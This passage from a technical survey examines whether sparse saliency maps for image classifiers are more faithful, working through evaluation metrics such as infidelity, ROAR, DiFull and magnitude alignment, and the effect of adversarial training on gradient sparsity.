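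Six kinds of map for the bird classifier had deletion correlations between 0.31 and 0.57, while all the insertion correlations were slightly negative. The brightness of these maps was therefore at best a moderate guide to how large an effect deletion or insertion had.

Some changes in sparsity still don't affect the correlation. Suppose the ten-pixel map with eight 1s and two 6s is exactly right, so that removing a strong pixel has six times the effect of removing a weak one. Its deletion correlation is 1. The squared map gives a strong pixel 36 times the attribution of a weak one, but its correlation is also 1, because two levels of attribution paired with two levels of effect always lie on a straight line. With three or more levels, squaring would usually lower the correlation, but adding a constant to every pixel never lowers it, however many levels there are.

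Infidelity, which Yeh and others proposed in 2019, is stricter. It makes many random changes I to the image x and compares the change in output that the map predicts with the actual one:

infidelity = average of (Σ Iᵢaᵢ − [F(x) − F(x − I)])²

Here aᵢ is the attribution of pixel i per unit of change, and lower infidelity is better. Suppose the ten pixels all have the value 1, and their true effects are 0.05 for each weak pixel and 0.3 for each strong one, for a total output of 1. If each change removes one pixel, the correct map has an infidelity of 0. The squared map, rescaled to add up to 1, predicts effects of 0.0125 and 0.45, which gives an infidelity of 0.0056. A blank map predicts no effect and gets 0.02. In this example the test ranks the maps sensibly, and the squared map's extra sparsity worsens its score.

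However, the result depends on how many pixels each change removes. Small changes can give a blank map a perfect score when the model has much more evidence than it needs. The capped sum from the previous section has 100 pixels, any ten of which are enough for the full output. If each change removes ten pixels, the output stays the same, so a blank map has a perfect infidelity of 0. The flat IG map predicts a fall of 0.1 each time, so its infidelity is 0.01. If each change removed 95 pixels, the output would fall by 0.5. The flat map would predict a fall of 0.95 and have an infidelity of 0.20, slightly better than the blank map's 0.25.

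### Magnitude alignment

Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, combine the insertion test with the attributions' values. As they restore the pixels, they plot two curves. One is the model's class probability, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The other is the share of the map's total absolute attribution restored so far. As a penalty, they subtract the average gap between the curves from the ordinary insertion score. For deletion, where lower is better, they add it.

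In the ten-pixel example, the correct map has an insertion area of 0.70 and no penalty. The squared map has the same area but a penalty of 0.15, so it scores 0.55. Like infidelity, the test penalizes the squared map for being too sparse for the model.

In Walker and colleagues' own example, a photograph of a warplane, the penalties moved the cleaner map from second place to first. A variant of IG had an insertion score of 0.992, and guided backpropagation, whose map looked much cleaner, had 0.975. Penalties of 0.183 and 0.067 lowered these scores to 0.809 and 0.908. Walker and colleagues regard this as a correction because they consider the faint attribution in the IG map to be noise.

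But here the new score measured little except sparsity. If the restored share of attribution at some step, D, is below the model's response, M, the score at that step is M − (M − D) = D, so the model's response cancels out. For any map, the area under the curve of D is (1 + G)/2, where G is the map's Gini index. So if the network recognises the image before most of the map's attribution has been restored, the final score depends only on the Gini index.

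This almost certainly happened with the warplane. An area of 0.992 means the network's confidence was near its maximum from the start, so the attribution curve must have been below the response almost everywhere. Scores of 0.809 and 0.908 correspond to Gini indices of about 0.62 and 0.82. The method also clips and rescales its curves, so these indices are approximate. A map with all its attribution in its first pixel would have scored close to 0.99, provided its other pixels were in a sensible order.

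This is the clearest case of a map scoring well merely by being sparse. It arises when a few pixels are enough to restore the prediction, and the previous section showed that the remaining pixels may also be enough on their own. Walker and colleagues also report that their score ranks methods more consistently than earlier tests do. That consistency is welcome, but the Gini index alone might rank them consistently too.

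### When a blank map wins

Researchers sometimes build a model so that they know which features it relies on and can compare saliency maps directly with that known answer. Even then, the way they measure the distance between the two can give better scores to maps that are nearly empty.

Suppose 4 pixels out of 100 matter, so the correct map has four 1s and 96 zeros. A blank map is wrong by 1 at four pixels, so its mean error is 0.04. Another map marks all four correctly but puts 0.05 on every other pixel. Its errors add up to 96 × 0.05 = 4.8, so its mean error is 0.048. The blank map scores better, even though only the other map shows which pixels matter.

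Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, ran a test of this kind on real networks. They trained a ResNet-50 to respond to planted triggers. For instance, a small smiley face on any photograph made it label the image "bullfrog". Each trigger was a 64-by-64-pixel patch in a 224-by-224-pixel image, about 8 per cent of the area. They computed maps for 100 such images with 16 methods and measured each map's mean absolute distance from a correct map, which had 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere.

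Most of the methods usually beat a simple edge detector, but most lost to a blank map almost every time. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image, frequently beat the blank map.

Scoring worse than a blank map doesn't necessarily make a map uninformative. Each unit of attribution on the trigger lowers a map's error by one unit, and each unit elsewhere raises it by one. A map therefore beats the blank one only if it puts more attribution on the trigger than on the rest of the image. A map that puts 40 per cent of its attribution on the trigger puts five times as much there as an even map would, but it still loses. Casper and colleagues similarly say that a map can be informative without outlining the whole trigger and nothing else. They add that the blank map is not a strong baseline, since marking a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else would be enough to beat it.

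The region the test treats as correct may also be too narrow. Two of the four patch triggers each worked on only one kind of photograph. A green star, for example, changed the network's answer to "orangutan" only on a picture of a wallet. The network's response depended on the wallet as well as the star, so a faithful map might have to show both. But the test counts any attribution on the wallet as an error.

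Casper and colleagues also compared the maps using correlation instead of distance. A blank map has no defined correlation with anything, so it cannot rank first. In the example with 100 pixels, the map with the faint background has a perfect correlation of 1. Occlusion was again the only method that consistently beat the edge detector, though a few others, including the simple gradient, beat it slightly on average. The blank map therefore did so well on distance because it was empty, but this doesn't explain why most of the methods had trouble finding the triggers.

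## Which kind of map does better when both are tested?

Neither concentrated nor scattered maps consistently do better when researchers compare methods on the same network and images. The sparsest method came first overall in one study and last in another. Gradient maps often fail to highlight the part of a picture that matters, while Grad-CAM can highlight an object that cannot have affected the score.

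### SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad

Hooker and colleagues ran an early large comparison with ROAR, which removes the top-ranked pixels and trains new networks on what is left. They compared 18 methods using a ResNet-50 and three photo datasets: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). They trained five networks at each of five removal levels for every method and dataset, for a total of 1,350 training runs.

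The simple gradient, IG with a black baseline, and guided backpropagation did no better than removing pixels at random. Three further tests combined the maps from 15 noisy copies of each image. Ordinary averaging, as in SmoothGrad, did worse than a single map despite needing far more computation. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each map before averaging, and VarGrad, which uses the variance of the maps instead of their average, both did far better than single maps and random removal. The pattern was the same on all three datasets.

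The comparison with random removal is not quite fair, because the new networks can learn from the shape of the regions removed using a real map. But SmoothGrad's maps usually look cleaner than single gradient maps, so its poor result suggests that a cleaner-looking map does not necessarily rank pixels better.

### What squaring adds

It is tempting to explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared by sparsity, since squaring exaggerates the difference between large and small values. But squaring before averaging also changes which pixels rank highest. If g is a pixel's derivative in one noisy copy and E is the average over copies, then

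E[g²] = (E[g])² + Var(g)

SmoothGrad estimates E[g], VarGrad estimates Var(g), and SmoothGrad-Squared estimates the whole sum. The table shows three pixels and four noisy copies.

| Pixel | Derivatives in the four copies | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

SmoothGrad ranks the pixels A, C, B, while SmoothGrad-Squared ranks them B, A, C and VarGrad ranks them B, C, A. ROAR uses only this order, so its result can change because of the different rankings but not because of the exaggerated contrast.

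*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) uses the name SmoothGrad-Squared for a different calculation, which squares the average instead of averaging the squares. This gives the three pixels values of 4, 0 and 1, which rank in the same order as SmoothGrad's. The good ROAR result therefore does not apply to this version. Other benchmarks, such as *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), also include squared variants, so the formula is worth checking.

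Squaring before averaging may make a map less sparse. Suppose a tenth of the pixels have a true gradient of τ, the rest have zero, and the gradients in each copy have independent noise with standard deviation τ. With very many copies, SmoothGrad gives the important pixels τ and the rest almost nothing, for a Gini index of about 0.9. SmoothGrad-Squared gives the important pixels 2τ² and the rest τ², for an index of only 0.08. VarGrad gives every pixel τ², for an index of 0. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad could both produce sparse maps if the gradients fluctuated much more on the object than elsewhere, but whether they do depends on the network.

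The signs of the derivatives may also play a part. Hooker and colleagues keep these signs in their formulas for the simple gradient and SmoothGrad, so if they ranked pixels by signed value, a strongly negative pixel would come last. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad avoid this problem because squares and variances are never negative. Signs are unlikely to be the full explanation, though, because the 18 methods included other squared estimates, and only these two beat random removal.

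VarGrad ignores the average derivative, so its success suggests that much of the gain comes from the fluctuations. It is not always faithful, though. In a linear classifier, each derivative is the same in every copy, so VarGrad produces a blank map however much the pixels matter.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) included SmoothGrad-Squared in its own ROAR test on CIFAR-100 because that method had been among the best in the earlier ROAR result.

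### Pixels that cannot matter

Some researchers avoid removal tests by building a network in which certain pixels cannot affect the score, so any attribution to those pixels must be wrong. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) did this with the convolutional networks VGG11 and ResNet-18. It used grids of four ImageNet photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence.

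They first ran the existing grid pointing game. The network processes a whole grid of photographs, and the method explains the score for one photograph's class. The result is the share of positive attribution that falls on that photograph, so a flat map gets 0.25 and a perfect one gets 1. The test's weakness is that the network can also use the other photographs. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, for example, the fur of one may raise the score for the other, and a faithful map should then highlight both.

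Their own test, DiFull, rules this out. The network processes each photograph separately and gives each its own final classification step, so the other three photographs can't influence its score. Rao and colleagues also put the same class in the top left and bottom right corners, to catch methods that highlight anything in that class whether or not the network used it.

The two tests produced opposite results. On the ordinary grid, Grad-CAM did well, but the simple gradient and IG did poorly, with positive attribution nearly as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. On the disconnected grid, the gradient methods were nearly perfect, while Grad-CAM did worse than on the ordinary grid because it highlighted both photographs of the repeated class.

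Grad-CAM's error comes from averaging the derivatives, which gives the disconnected photographs the same weights as the correct one. Layer-CAM, a related method, avoids this error because it does not average the derivatives.

The method from *RISE*, which scores pixels by how the network responds to randomly masked images, did poorly on both tests. It raises the scores of pixels in the wrong photograph whenever a mask happens to leave them visible together with important ones. Occlusion did well on the disconnected grid, since covering a disconnected photograph does not change the score being explained.

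The gradient methods' near-perfect result is weak evidence that their maps are faithful. A disconnected pixel has a derivative of exactly zero, so these methods cannot give it any attribution. This guarantee rarely applies in an ordinary network, where almost every pixel has some connection to the score. As Rao and colleagues acknowledge, DiFull also cannot measure whether the map is right inside the correct photograph, so a map with a single random pixel there would get a perfect score. The test can therefore prove that Grad-CAM wrongly gives attribution to disconnected pixels, but not that a speckled gradient map is right.

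### Planted reasoning

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) went further and chose the rule that each network would learn. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels, with up to three white objects on black: a letter (A or B), a box 10 pixels wide and a box 4 pixels wide. For each of seven rules, they labelled images by that rule, trained a small convolutional network on them, and checked on new images that the network followed the rule.

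Two of the rules are simple, such as "answer 1 if the large box is present". The other five involve several objects. One requires both boxes. In another, the answer depends on the small box if the large box is present and on the letter if not. A map succeeds if more than half of its total attribution falls on the objects that the rule uses in that image.

The simple gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did poorly even with the simple rules. IG, LRP, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM passed on average, although the maps got worse when irrelevant objects were present. With the complex rules, IG, LRP and DeepLIFT barely reached the threshold on average, while Grad-CAM fell further. Some individual cases were much worse than the averages.

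The scattered maps may have failed partly because of how the test adds up attribution. The large box has 100 pixels and the rest of the image has 3,996. If every pixel outside the box is 3 per cent as bright as a pixel inside it, the box gets 45 per cent of the total and the map fails, although the box is easy to see. The test also penalises blurry maps. An evenly bright patch of 20 by 20 pixels centred on the box puts only a quarter of its attribution inside the box.

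However, the study also used a measure that ignores faint haze. It blurs the map, keeps only the brightest pixels, as many as there are pixels in the relevant objects, and measures their overlap with those objects. The results were consistent with the main ones, so haze is probably not the only reason for the failures.

IG's success may be weak evidence of its faithfulness, because the test images favour it. With a black baseline, all of IG's attribution has to fall on the white objects. In an image with both boxes and no letter, the large box holds 100 of the 116 white pixels, or 86 per cent. A copy of the image, used as a saliency map, would therefore pass the test for the large-box rule without using any information about the network.

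The example maps support this suspicion. IG highlighted nearly every object in every image, whichever rule the network followed, so a user could not work out the rule from the map. When Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst-case results fell far below the threshold, even for the simple rules.

The map that the study treats as correct is also open to question for some of the complex rules. In one rule, the large box determines whether the small box or the letter matters. If an image contains the large box and an A, the answer is 0, and the study counts only the large box as relevant. But the answer is still 0 if the large box is removed and only the A remains, so a method that measures the effect of removing objects could reasonably give the box little attribution. This objection applies to particular images and does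 not explain the failures with the simple rules.

### The sparsest of four methods

*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) measured both sparsity and the effect of removing highlighted regions. It compared its own method with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ (a variant with different weights) and Eigen-CAM. Eigen-CAM's map is the first principal component of a layer's feature maps, which is the strongest pattern they share.

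The removal test ranks square patches by average attribution and sets them to zero in that order. The score is the area under the curve of the drop in class probability, so higher is better, unlike with the usual deletion score. The sparsity measure is nearly the same as Hoyer sparsity for large images. The table shows five of the network and dataset combinations. TinyImageNet contains images of everyday objects, and DermaMNIST contains images of skin lesions.

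| Network and dataset | Sparsity, Grad-CAM | Sparsity, Eigen-CAM | Removal score, Grad-CAM | Removal score, Eigen-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.258 | 0.617 | 0.629 | 0.647 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 0.404 | 0.695 | 0.718 | 0.632 |
| EfficientNet-B0, TinyImageNet | 0.599 | 0.758 | 0.720 | 0.659 |
| EfficientNet-B0, DermaMNIST | 0.545 | 0.812 | 0.561 | 0.559 |
| RegNetY-400MF, DermaMNIST | 0.624 | 0.775 | 0.516 | 0.460 |

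Caicedo and colleagues found that Eigen-CAM was the sparsest method in every combination of network and dataset they measured. It also had the lowest average removal score over all 24 combinations of four convolutional networks and six datasets, 0.572 against 0.606 for Grad-CAM, and came last or tied for last in 21 of them. They conclude that a concentrated explanation does not by itself indicate that the highlighted regions contain evidence for the class.

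Eigen-CAM scored best in two combinations, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. These were the only two in which the network processed images at 32 by 32 pixels, so resolution may have affected the ranking.

This is a counterexample to the idea that sparser maps are always more faithful, but it does not show that sparsity made Eigen-CAM worse. Eigen-CAM never uses the class score, so if a photograph contains a dog and a cat, it produces the same map for both classes. That would be a handicap at any level of sparsity.

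The result is different for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which both use the class score. Their sparsity differs in eight of the nine combinations with sparsity figures, and in six of those eight, the sparser method also had the better removal score. The differences are mostly small, and each sparsity figure comes from only 20 to 50 images, so this is at most a hint that sparser maps can also be more faithful among similar methods.

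### Expected Grad-CAM

Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Grad-CAM*, claim that a map can become more concentrated, faithful and stable at the same time. Grad-CAM uses derivatives at the image itself, and these derivatives can be close to zero when the score is saturated. Expected Grad-CAM averages derivatives at points between the image and other images from the dataset, and adds a smoothing step.

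On ImageNet photographs with the VGG-16 network, its maps had a sparseness of 0.47, compared with 0.35 to 0.40 for nine related methods. It also had the best insertion score, 0.65 against 0.62 for the runner-up, and the lowest infidelity. Its deletion score of 0.09 only tied with three of the others. Its lead in insertion was smaller on the other two networks, with 0.87 against 0.86 on ResNet-50 and 0.52 against 0.51 on AlexNet.

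Even these maps were not very concentrated. Their entropy was 10.43 (using natural logarithms), the same as that of a map spread evenly over about 34,000 of the image's 50,176 pixels. Grad-CAM's entropy of 10.56 corresponds to about 39,000 pixels.

Calculated from the paper's figures, the correlation between sparseness and insertion score across all ten methods on VGG-16 is 0.60. But this depends on two methods, Expected Grad-CAM, which scored best on both measures, and Smooth Grad-CAM++, which scored worst on both. Among the other eight, the correlation is −0.26.

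Sparser maps tend to do better on infidelity, for which lower scores are better. The correlation between infidelity and sparseness is −0.75 across all ten methods and −0.51 without the same two. The sparseness of the remaining eight ranges only from 0.36 to 0.40, which is too narrow to settle whether sparser maps are more faithful, but the sign of the relationship depends on which test is used.

Some of the evidence is harder to interpret. Buono and colleagues' results table marks lower values as better for a test called pixel flipping, yet they treat Expected Grad-CAM's value of 62.39, the highest on that test, as favourable. Either the table's marking or the claim must be wrong. They also criticise other methods for highlighting the sky in a photograph labelled "lakeside" because the sky is unrelated to the label, but this is a judgement of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

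The paper acknowledges in its conclusion that stronger smoothing makes maps easier for people to interpret but can conflict with current measures of faithfulness.

All the networks in these two studies are convolutional, whereas Poolpol and colleagues' example of a diffuse map that did well came from a transformer.

### Blurring the same map

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of concentration, because the methods differ in other ways. Eigen-CAM ignores the class, Expected Grad-CAM uses different baselines, and Grad-CAM works on a late layer while IG attributes to the input pixels. Rao and colleagues ran two experiments that come closer to changing one thing at a time.

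In one comparison, they applied every method to the same layer. IG computed at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels located the right photograph on the ordinary grid about as well as Grad-CAM, and it remained nearly perfect on the disconnected grid. Grad-CAM's advantage over IG on the ordinary grid therefore came mostly from explaining a much smaller part of the network.

In the other, they blurred finished IG maps, leaving the network and the original attributions unchanged. The strongest blur had a standard deviation of about 64 pixels on a grid 448 pixels wide. With VGG11, the blurred IG maps scored higher than Grad-CAM on the ordinary grid, even though they still covered the whole network. On the disconnected grid, the blur slightly lowered IG's score.

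Whether blurring helps depends on whether there is noise to remove. On the ordinary grid, the wrong photographs contain many positive and negative attributions. If four neighbouring pixels have +1, −1, +1 and −1, they add 2 to the positive total before blurring and almost nothing afterwards. The test only requires the attribution to fall in the right quarter of the picture, so losing detail barely affects the score. On the disconnected grid, the wrong photographs already have attributions of exactly zero, so blurring cannot improve them and spreads some attribution into them from the correct photograph.

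The benefit also depends on the network. Rao and colleagues also blurred maps from a simpler method that multiplies each pixel's value by its derivative. This helped greatly with VGG11 but not with ResNet-18, which uses batch normalisation. The improvement disappeared when they tested a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation. They think batch normalisation makes the signs of the attributions close to random, so adding up neighbouring pixels would cancel real evidence along with the noise.

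## Does training a model for sparse gradients make its explanations more faithful?

Rao and colleagues' blurring experiment changed only the maps, whereas adversarial training changes the network itself. Engineers developed it to stop attackers from fooling a classifier with changes too small for people to notice. At each step of training, an attack searches for a small change to the image that raises the network's loss (the error that training tries to reduce), and the network then learns from the altered image. The simple gradient maps of networks trained this way are usually sparser, even though nothing is removed from the maps afterward. It is less clear that they are more faithful, partly because the maps being compared explain two different networks.

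### Why a limit on each pixel favours sparse gradients

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values and δ the attacker's change to the image. For small changes, the loss rises by about

δ·g = Σ δᵢgᵢ

The attacker may change each value by at most ε. No term in the sum affects another, so the best attack sets δᵢ to +ε where gᵢ is positive and to −ε where it is negative. Each term is then ε|gᵢ|, and the largest possible rise is

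max δ·g = ε Σ|gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁

Training on attacked images therefore roughly minimises the ordinary loss plus ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. Small gradients spread over many pixels can add up to a large penalty. If each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image has a gradient of only 0.001 and ε is 8/255, the attack raises the loss by about 4.7, as much as if a single value had a gradient of 150.

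Halving every derivative could also reduce the L1 norm, without changing the Gini index, but the network can shrink its derivatives only so far because it still has to tell the classes apart. Suppose one pixel is brighter by 1 in boats than in cars, another is brighter by 0.5, and a weighted sum of the two has to differ by 1 between the classes. The weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) both work. With an ε of 0.1, an attack can shift the sum by 0.10 under the first weights and by 0.12 under the second, so adversarial training pushes the network toward the first, sparser weights.

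The result depends on the kind of attack. If the attack is limited by the total length of the change (its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) instead of by the change to each pixel, the largest rise is ε‖g‖₂. An attack of length 0.1 then shifts the first sum by 0.10 and the second by 0.09, so the scattered weights are now safer.

Saliency maps show the gradient of an output, not of the loss, but Gong and colleagues relate the two gradients. If the network gives the correct class a probability of p, the cross-entropy loss is −log p, and its gradient is the gradient of p divided by −p. (Their formula multiplies by p instead of dividing, which makes no difference once p is close to 1.) Dividing a whole map by one number doesn't change its Gini index, so if the loss gradient is sparse, the map of p is equally sparse.

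The derivation is only approximate for deep networks. Gong and colleagues bound its error by λε²/2 for a change of Euclidean length ε, where λ limits how fast the gradient can vary. Changing each of N values by ε gives a length of ε√N, so the bound becomes N times larger. ReLU networks have no finite λ, because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off.

Their experiments also show that the penalty alone does not fully explain the results. Adding the norm of the gradient directly to the loss, without any attacks, did not make the maps clean, which they attribute to the difficulty of the optimisation. When the aim was a small L1 norm, multi-step attacks, though usually stronger, gave less sparse maps than one-step attacks.

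### One-layer networks

For a single-layer network, the penalty is exact. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) considers a classifier that computes a weighted sum Σwᵢxᵢ and has a loss of h(−yΣwᵢxᵢ), where the label y is +1 or −1 and h is convex and never decreases. The worst attack moves the weighted sum towards the wrong class by ε‖w‖₁, so the loss becomes h(ε‖w‖₁ − yΣwᵢxᵢ).

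They shift each input so that its averages in the two classes are aᵢ and −aᵢ. The size of aᵢ then measures how strongly the input is associated with the label. Their theorem describes the average change to the weights in one step of training. If an input is independent of the others within each class, and its weight has the same sign as aᵢ, the weight moves away from zero by at most

c(|aᵢ| − ε)

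Here c is the average slope of the loss, which is never negative. With an ε of 0.1, the weight of an input of strength 0.03 is pushed towards zero on average, while the weight of an input of strength 0.4 can still grow. The theorem also covers groups of inputs. It does not describe the finished network. A weight of exactly zero gets an average push of c·aᵢ away from zero, so the weights of weak inputs may hover near zero without settling at exactly zero.

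In these networks, sparse weights also give sparse IG maps. Chalasani and colleagues show that for a one-layer network F with baseline x′,

IGᵢ(x) = [F(x) − F(x′)] × wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) / Σ wₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)

Each input receives its share of the change in the weighted sum, and an input with a weight of zero receives nothing.

To see whether this extends to deep networks, they compared adversarial training with L1 weight regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of the weights. The table shows how much each method raised the Gini index of IG attributions and lowered accuracy compared with ordinary training. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing. Mushroom and Spambase are tabular datasets about mushrooms and emails, for which they used one-layer models.

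| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Gini gain, L1 on weights | Accuracy loss, adversarial | Accuracy loss, L1 on weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 0.008 | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.57% | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The two approaches work about equally well for one-layer models, but adversarial training gives much larger gains for the deep image networks. A likely reason is that adversarial training penalises the gradient directly, whereas a deep network with sparse weights can still have a dense gradient. If every unit connects to only three units in the layer below, ten layers can link the output to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pixels, more than a 224 by 224 image contains.

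The comparison covers sparsity and accuracy but not faithfulness. Chalasani and colleagues value sparsity because it makes explanations concise, and in their ideal map only truly predictive inputs have significant attributions. This ideal constrains both the model and the map, because a network may well rely on inputs that predict the label poorly.

### Two-layer networks

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the theory to two-class networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They minimise the sum of the ordinary loss, ε times a measure of how steeply an attack can push the output towards the wrong class, and λ times half the sum of the squared weights (weight decay). Minimising this sum is equivalent to adversarial training only for certain losses, but the two gave very similar results in their CIFAR-10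 experiments.

The theorem lets the number of images n and the number of hidden units grow without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero, with their ratio λ/ε approaching a positive number α. The best networks then converge, at least along a subsequence, to a classifier f with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all classifiers with that loss, f has the smallest value of

average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α × complexity of f

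The complexity of f is the smallest weight-decay penalty with which a network of any width, even infinite, could compute f. The L1 norm appears because the attacks can change each pixel only by a limited amount, and other limits lead to other norms. For a linear classifier, the sum is ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, which resembles a standard penalty used to make weights sparse.

The proof assumes that the two classes have continuous probability densities, that every possible image has a positive density in at least one class, and that a function of finite complexity achieves the lowest loss. It also requires ε to shrink slowly enough for the ratio log³ᐟ²(n)/(ε√n) to approach zero. Lunk and colleagues give ε = n^(−1/3) as a valid choice. With a million images, ε would be 0.01 and the ratio would still be about 5, so the theorem gives no guarantee for datasets of ordinary size.

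A more serious limitation is that, in the theorem, the gradient penalty only determines which of several classifiers with equally low loss is selected. Lunk and colleagues list cross-entropy among the losses the theorem covers, but cross-entropy is strictly convex. If two different classifiers both had the lowest loss, averaging their scores would give an even lower loss, so there can be only one best classifier and the penalty has no effect. With absolute error, the best classifiers can differ only where both classes are equally likely, as in a strip of the paper's toy example. In practice ε is not zero, and the penalty can lead to a network with a higher loss but a smaller gradient. This trade-off is more likely to explain the sparse maps of real networks than the selection the theorem describes.

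The penalty averages over images as well as pixels, so a network can reduce it by making the gradient zero for most images. Lunk and colleagues expect this to happen, with sparse gradients remaining mainly for images near the boundary between classes. As with the capped sum, the simple gradient map of a confidently classified photograph could then be almost blank even though its pixels matter.

Their experiments support the basic mechanism better than the theorem does. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of ε and five random seeds for each. A larger ε gave gradients with a smaller L1 norm and more values below fixed thresholds. Shrinking the whole gradient would do the same, but Hoyer sparsity, which ignores overall size, also rose. ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet showed the same trends. As the two-pixel example would suggest, neither weight decay nor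 training against L2-bounded attacks raised Hoyer sparsity.

### Does DiffROAR rise with sparsity?

Gong and colleagues measured both properties on ImageNette, using EfficientNet, a type of convolutional network. They varied the limits on the attacks to produce different gradient penalties. The group norm penalises patches instead of single pixels, which is meant to connect the bright areas. The elastic net adds the squared gradient to the L1 norm, which should make the sparsity pattern more stable. The table shows some of their settings. DiffROAR is the accuracy obtainable from a map's top-ranked pixels minus the accuracy obtainable from its bottom-ranked pixels, so higher is better.

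| Training | Gini index | DiffROAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.53% | 1.81% | 89.04% |
| L1, ε = 0.01 | 56.73% | 2.95% | 90.46% |
| L1, ε = 0.05 | 62.04% | 2.12% | 84.13% |
| L1, ε = 0.10 | 65.53% | 1.97% | 78.85% |
| Group norm, ε = 0.10 | 50.07% | 2.57% | 86.83% |
| Group norm, ε = 1.00 | 52.70% | 0.40% | 83.80% |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 57.35% | 3.24% | 87.67% |

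Light training with the L1 method improved every measure, including accuracy. Stronger attacks made the maps even sparser, but DiffROAR fell back almost to the level of standard training. The group norm at ε = 1.00 gave sparser maps than standard training but a clearly worse DiffROAR score.

The correlation between the Gini index and DiffROAR, calculated from all 13 networks in the paper's table, is only 0.22. Among the nine networks trained with the L1 or elastic net penalties, it is −0.89. These nine differ mainly in penalty strength, so they are not independent evidence, but they show that sparsity can keep rising after faithfulness starts to fall. Too strong a penalty may force the network to discard useful information, which would also explain the loss of accuracy.

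All the DiffROAR scores are low. Even the best map's top pixels scored only 3.24 points higher than its bottom pixels, averaged over three training runs at each of nine removal levels. Gong and colleagues do not give the spread between runs in their table, so the difference between 1.97 and 1.81 may be due to chance.

Shah and colleagues had already found that the gradients of ordinary networks can fail the test badly, while those of adversarially trained networks pass it. Some adversarial training helped in both studies, but in Gong and colleagues' results the sparsest maps did not benefit the most.

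### Images with a known answer

Gong and colleagues also used artificial images in which some pixels carry the features that distinguish the classes, others only indicate where the object is, and the rest are background. They trained a ResNet-34 on these images and compared its simple gradient maps with the correct regions.

L1 adversarial training raised the share of distinguishing pixels that the map highlighted (the recall) from 44.47 per cent under standard training to 65.06 per cent. The share of highlighted pixels that were distinguishing (the precision) rose from 16.22 to 30.84 per cent, and the share of non-distinguishing pixels that the map highlighted fell from 10.22 to 4.70 per cent.

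When the test also required maps to mark the location pixels as a separate, weaker class, recall fell from 9.86 to 6.41 per cent and precision from 32.58 to 29.20 per cent. Gong and colleagues attribute this to sparsity, which dimmed the location pixels along with the background. That dimming is a fault only if the network still uses the location pixels, since a faithful map should leave unused pixels dark.

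The correct regions come from how the images were made, not from what either network learned. With standard training, the map was brighter on the location pixels than on the distinguishing ones. The map could be wrong, or it could accurately reflect a network that depends on the object's position or outline. Higher recall after adversarial training may therefore mean that the network now uses better features, even if the explanation method is no more accurate than before. Hiding the location pixels from both networks would help separate these possibilities.

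### A new map for a new network

The two-pixel example shows that a sparser map after retraining is not evidence that the old map was unfaithful. Ordinary training might produce the weights (0.8, 0.4) and adversarial training the weights (1, 0). The Gini index rises from 0.17 to 0.50, but faithfulness doesn't improve, because both models are linear and the simple gradient describes each of them exactly. Using the second map to explain the old model would hide the fact that the old model's score falls by 0.4 when the second pixel goes from white to black.

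In real networks, the change in behaviour is often large. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) report in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* that adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 90.9 to 80.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 96.3 to 70.8 per cent on ImageNette. A network that makes that many more mistakes probably uses different evidence. Its map doesn't help someone who has to explain a decision the original network has already made.

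Retraining can still be the right choice for someone who hasn't chosen a network yet. It may also make the maps depend less on the random seed. Gong and colleagues trained pairs of networks with different seeds and slightly different training images, and adversarial training made the maps within a pair considerably more alike. They also tested Sparsified SmoothGrad on pairs trained the ordinary way. The maps within a pair scored well on structural similarity because they were mostly dark, but their brightest pixels were in different places.

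A sparse gradient does not guarantee that the network ignores the pixels where the gradient is near zero. Suppose one background pixel adds 0 to the score when its brightness is below 0.45 and 1 when its brightness is above 0.55, with a steep rise in between. At a brightness of 0.9, the derivative is zero. An attack that can change the pixel by only 0.03 has no effect either, so adversarial training does not penalize this dependence. Yet blacking out the pixel lowers the score by 1. Adversarial training makes the gradient a better guide to the effect of changes of the size used in the attacks, which are usually much smaller than deleting a pixel.

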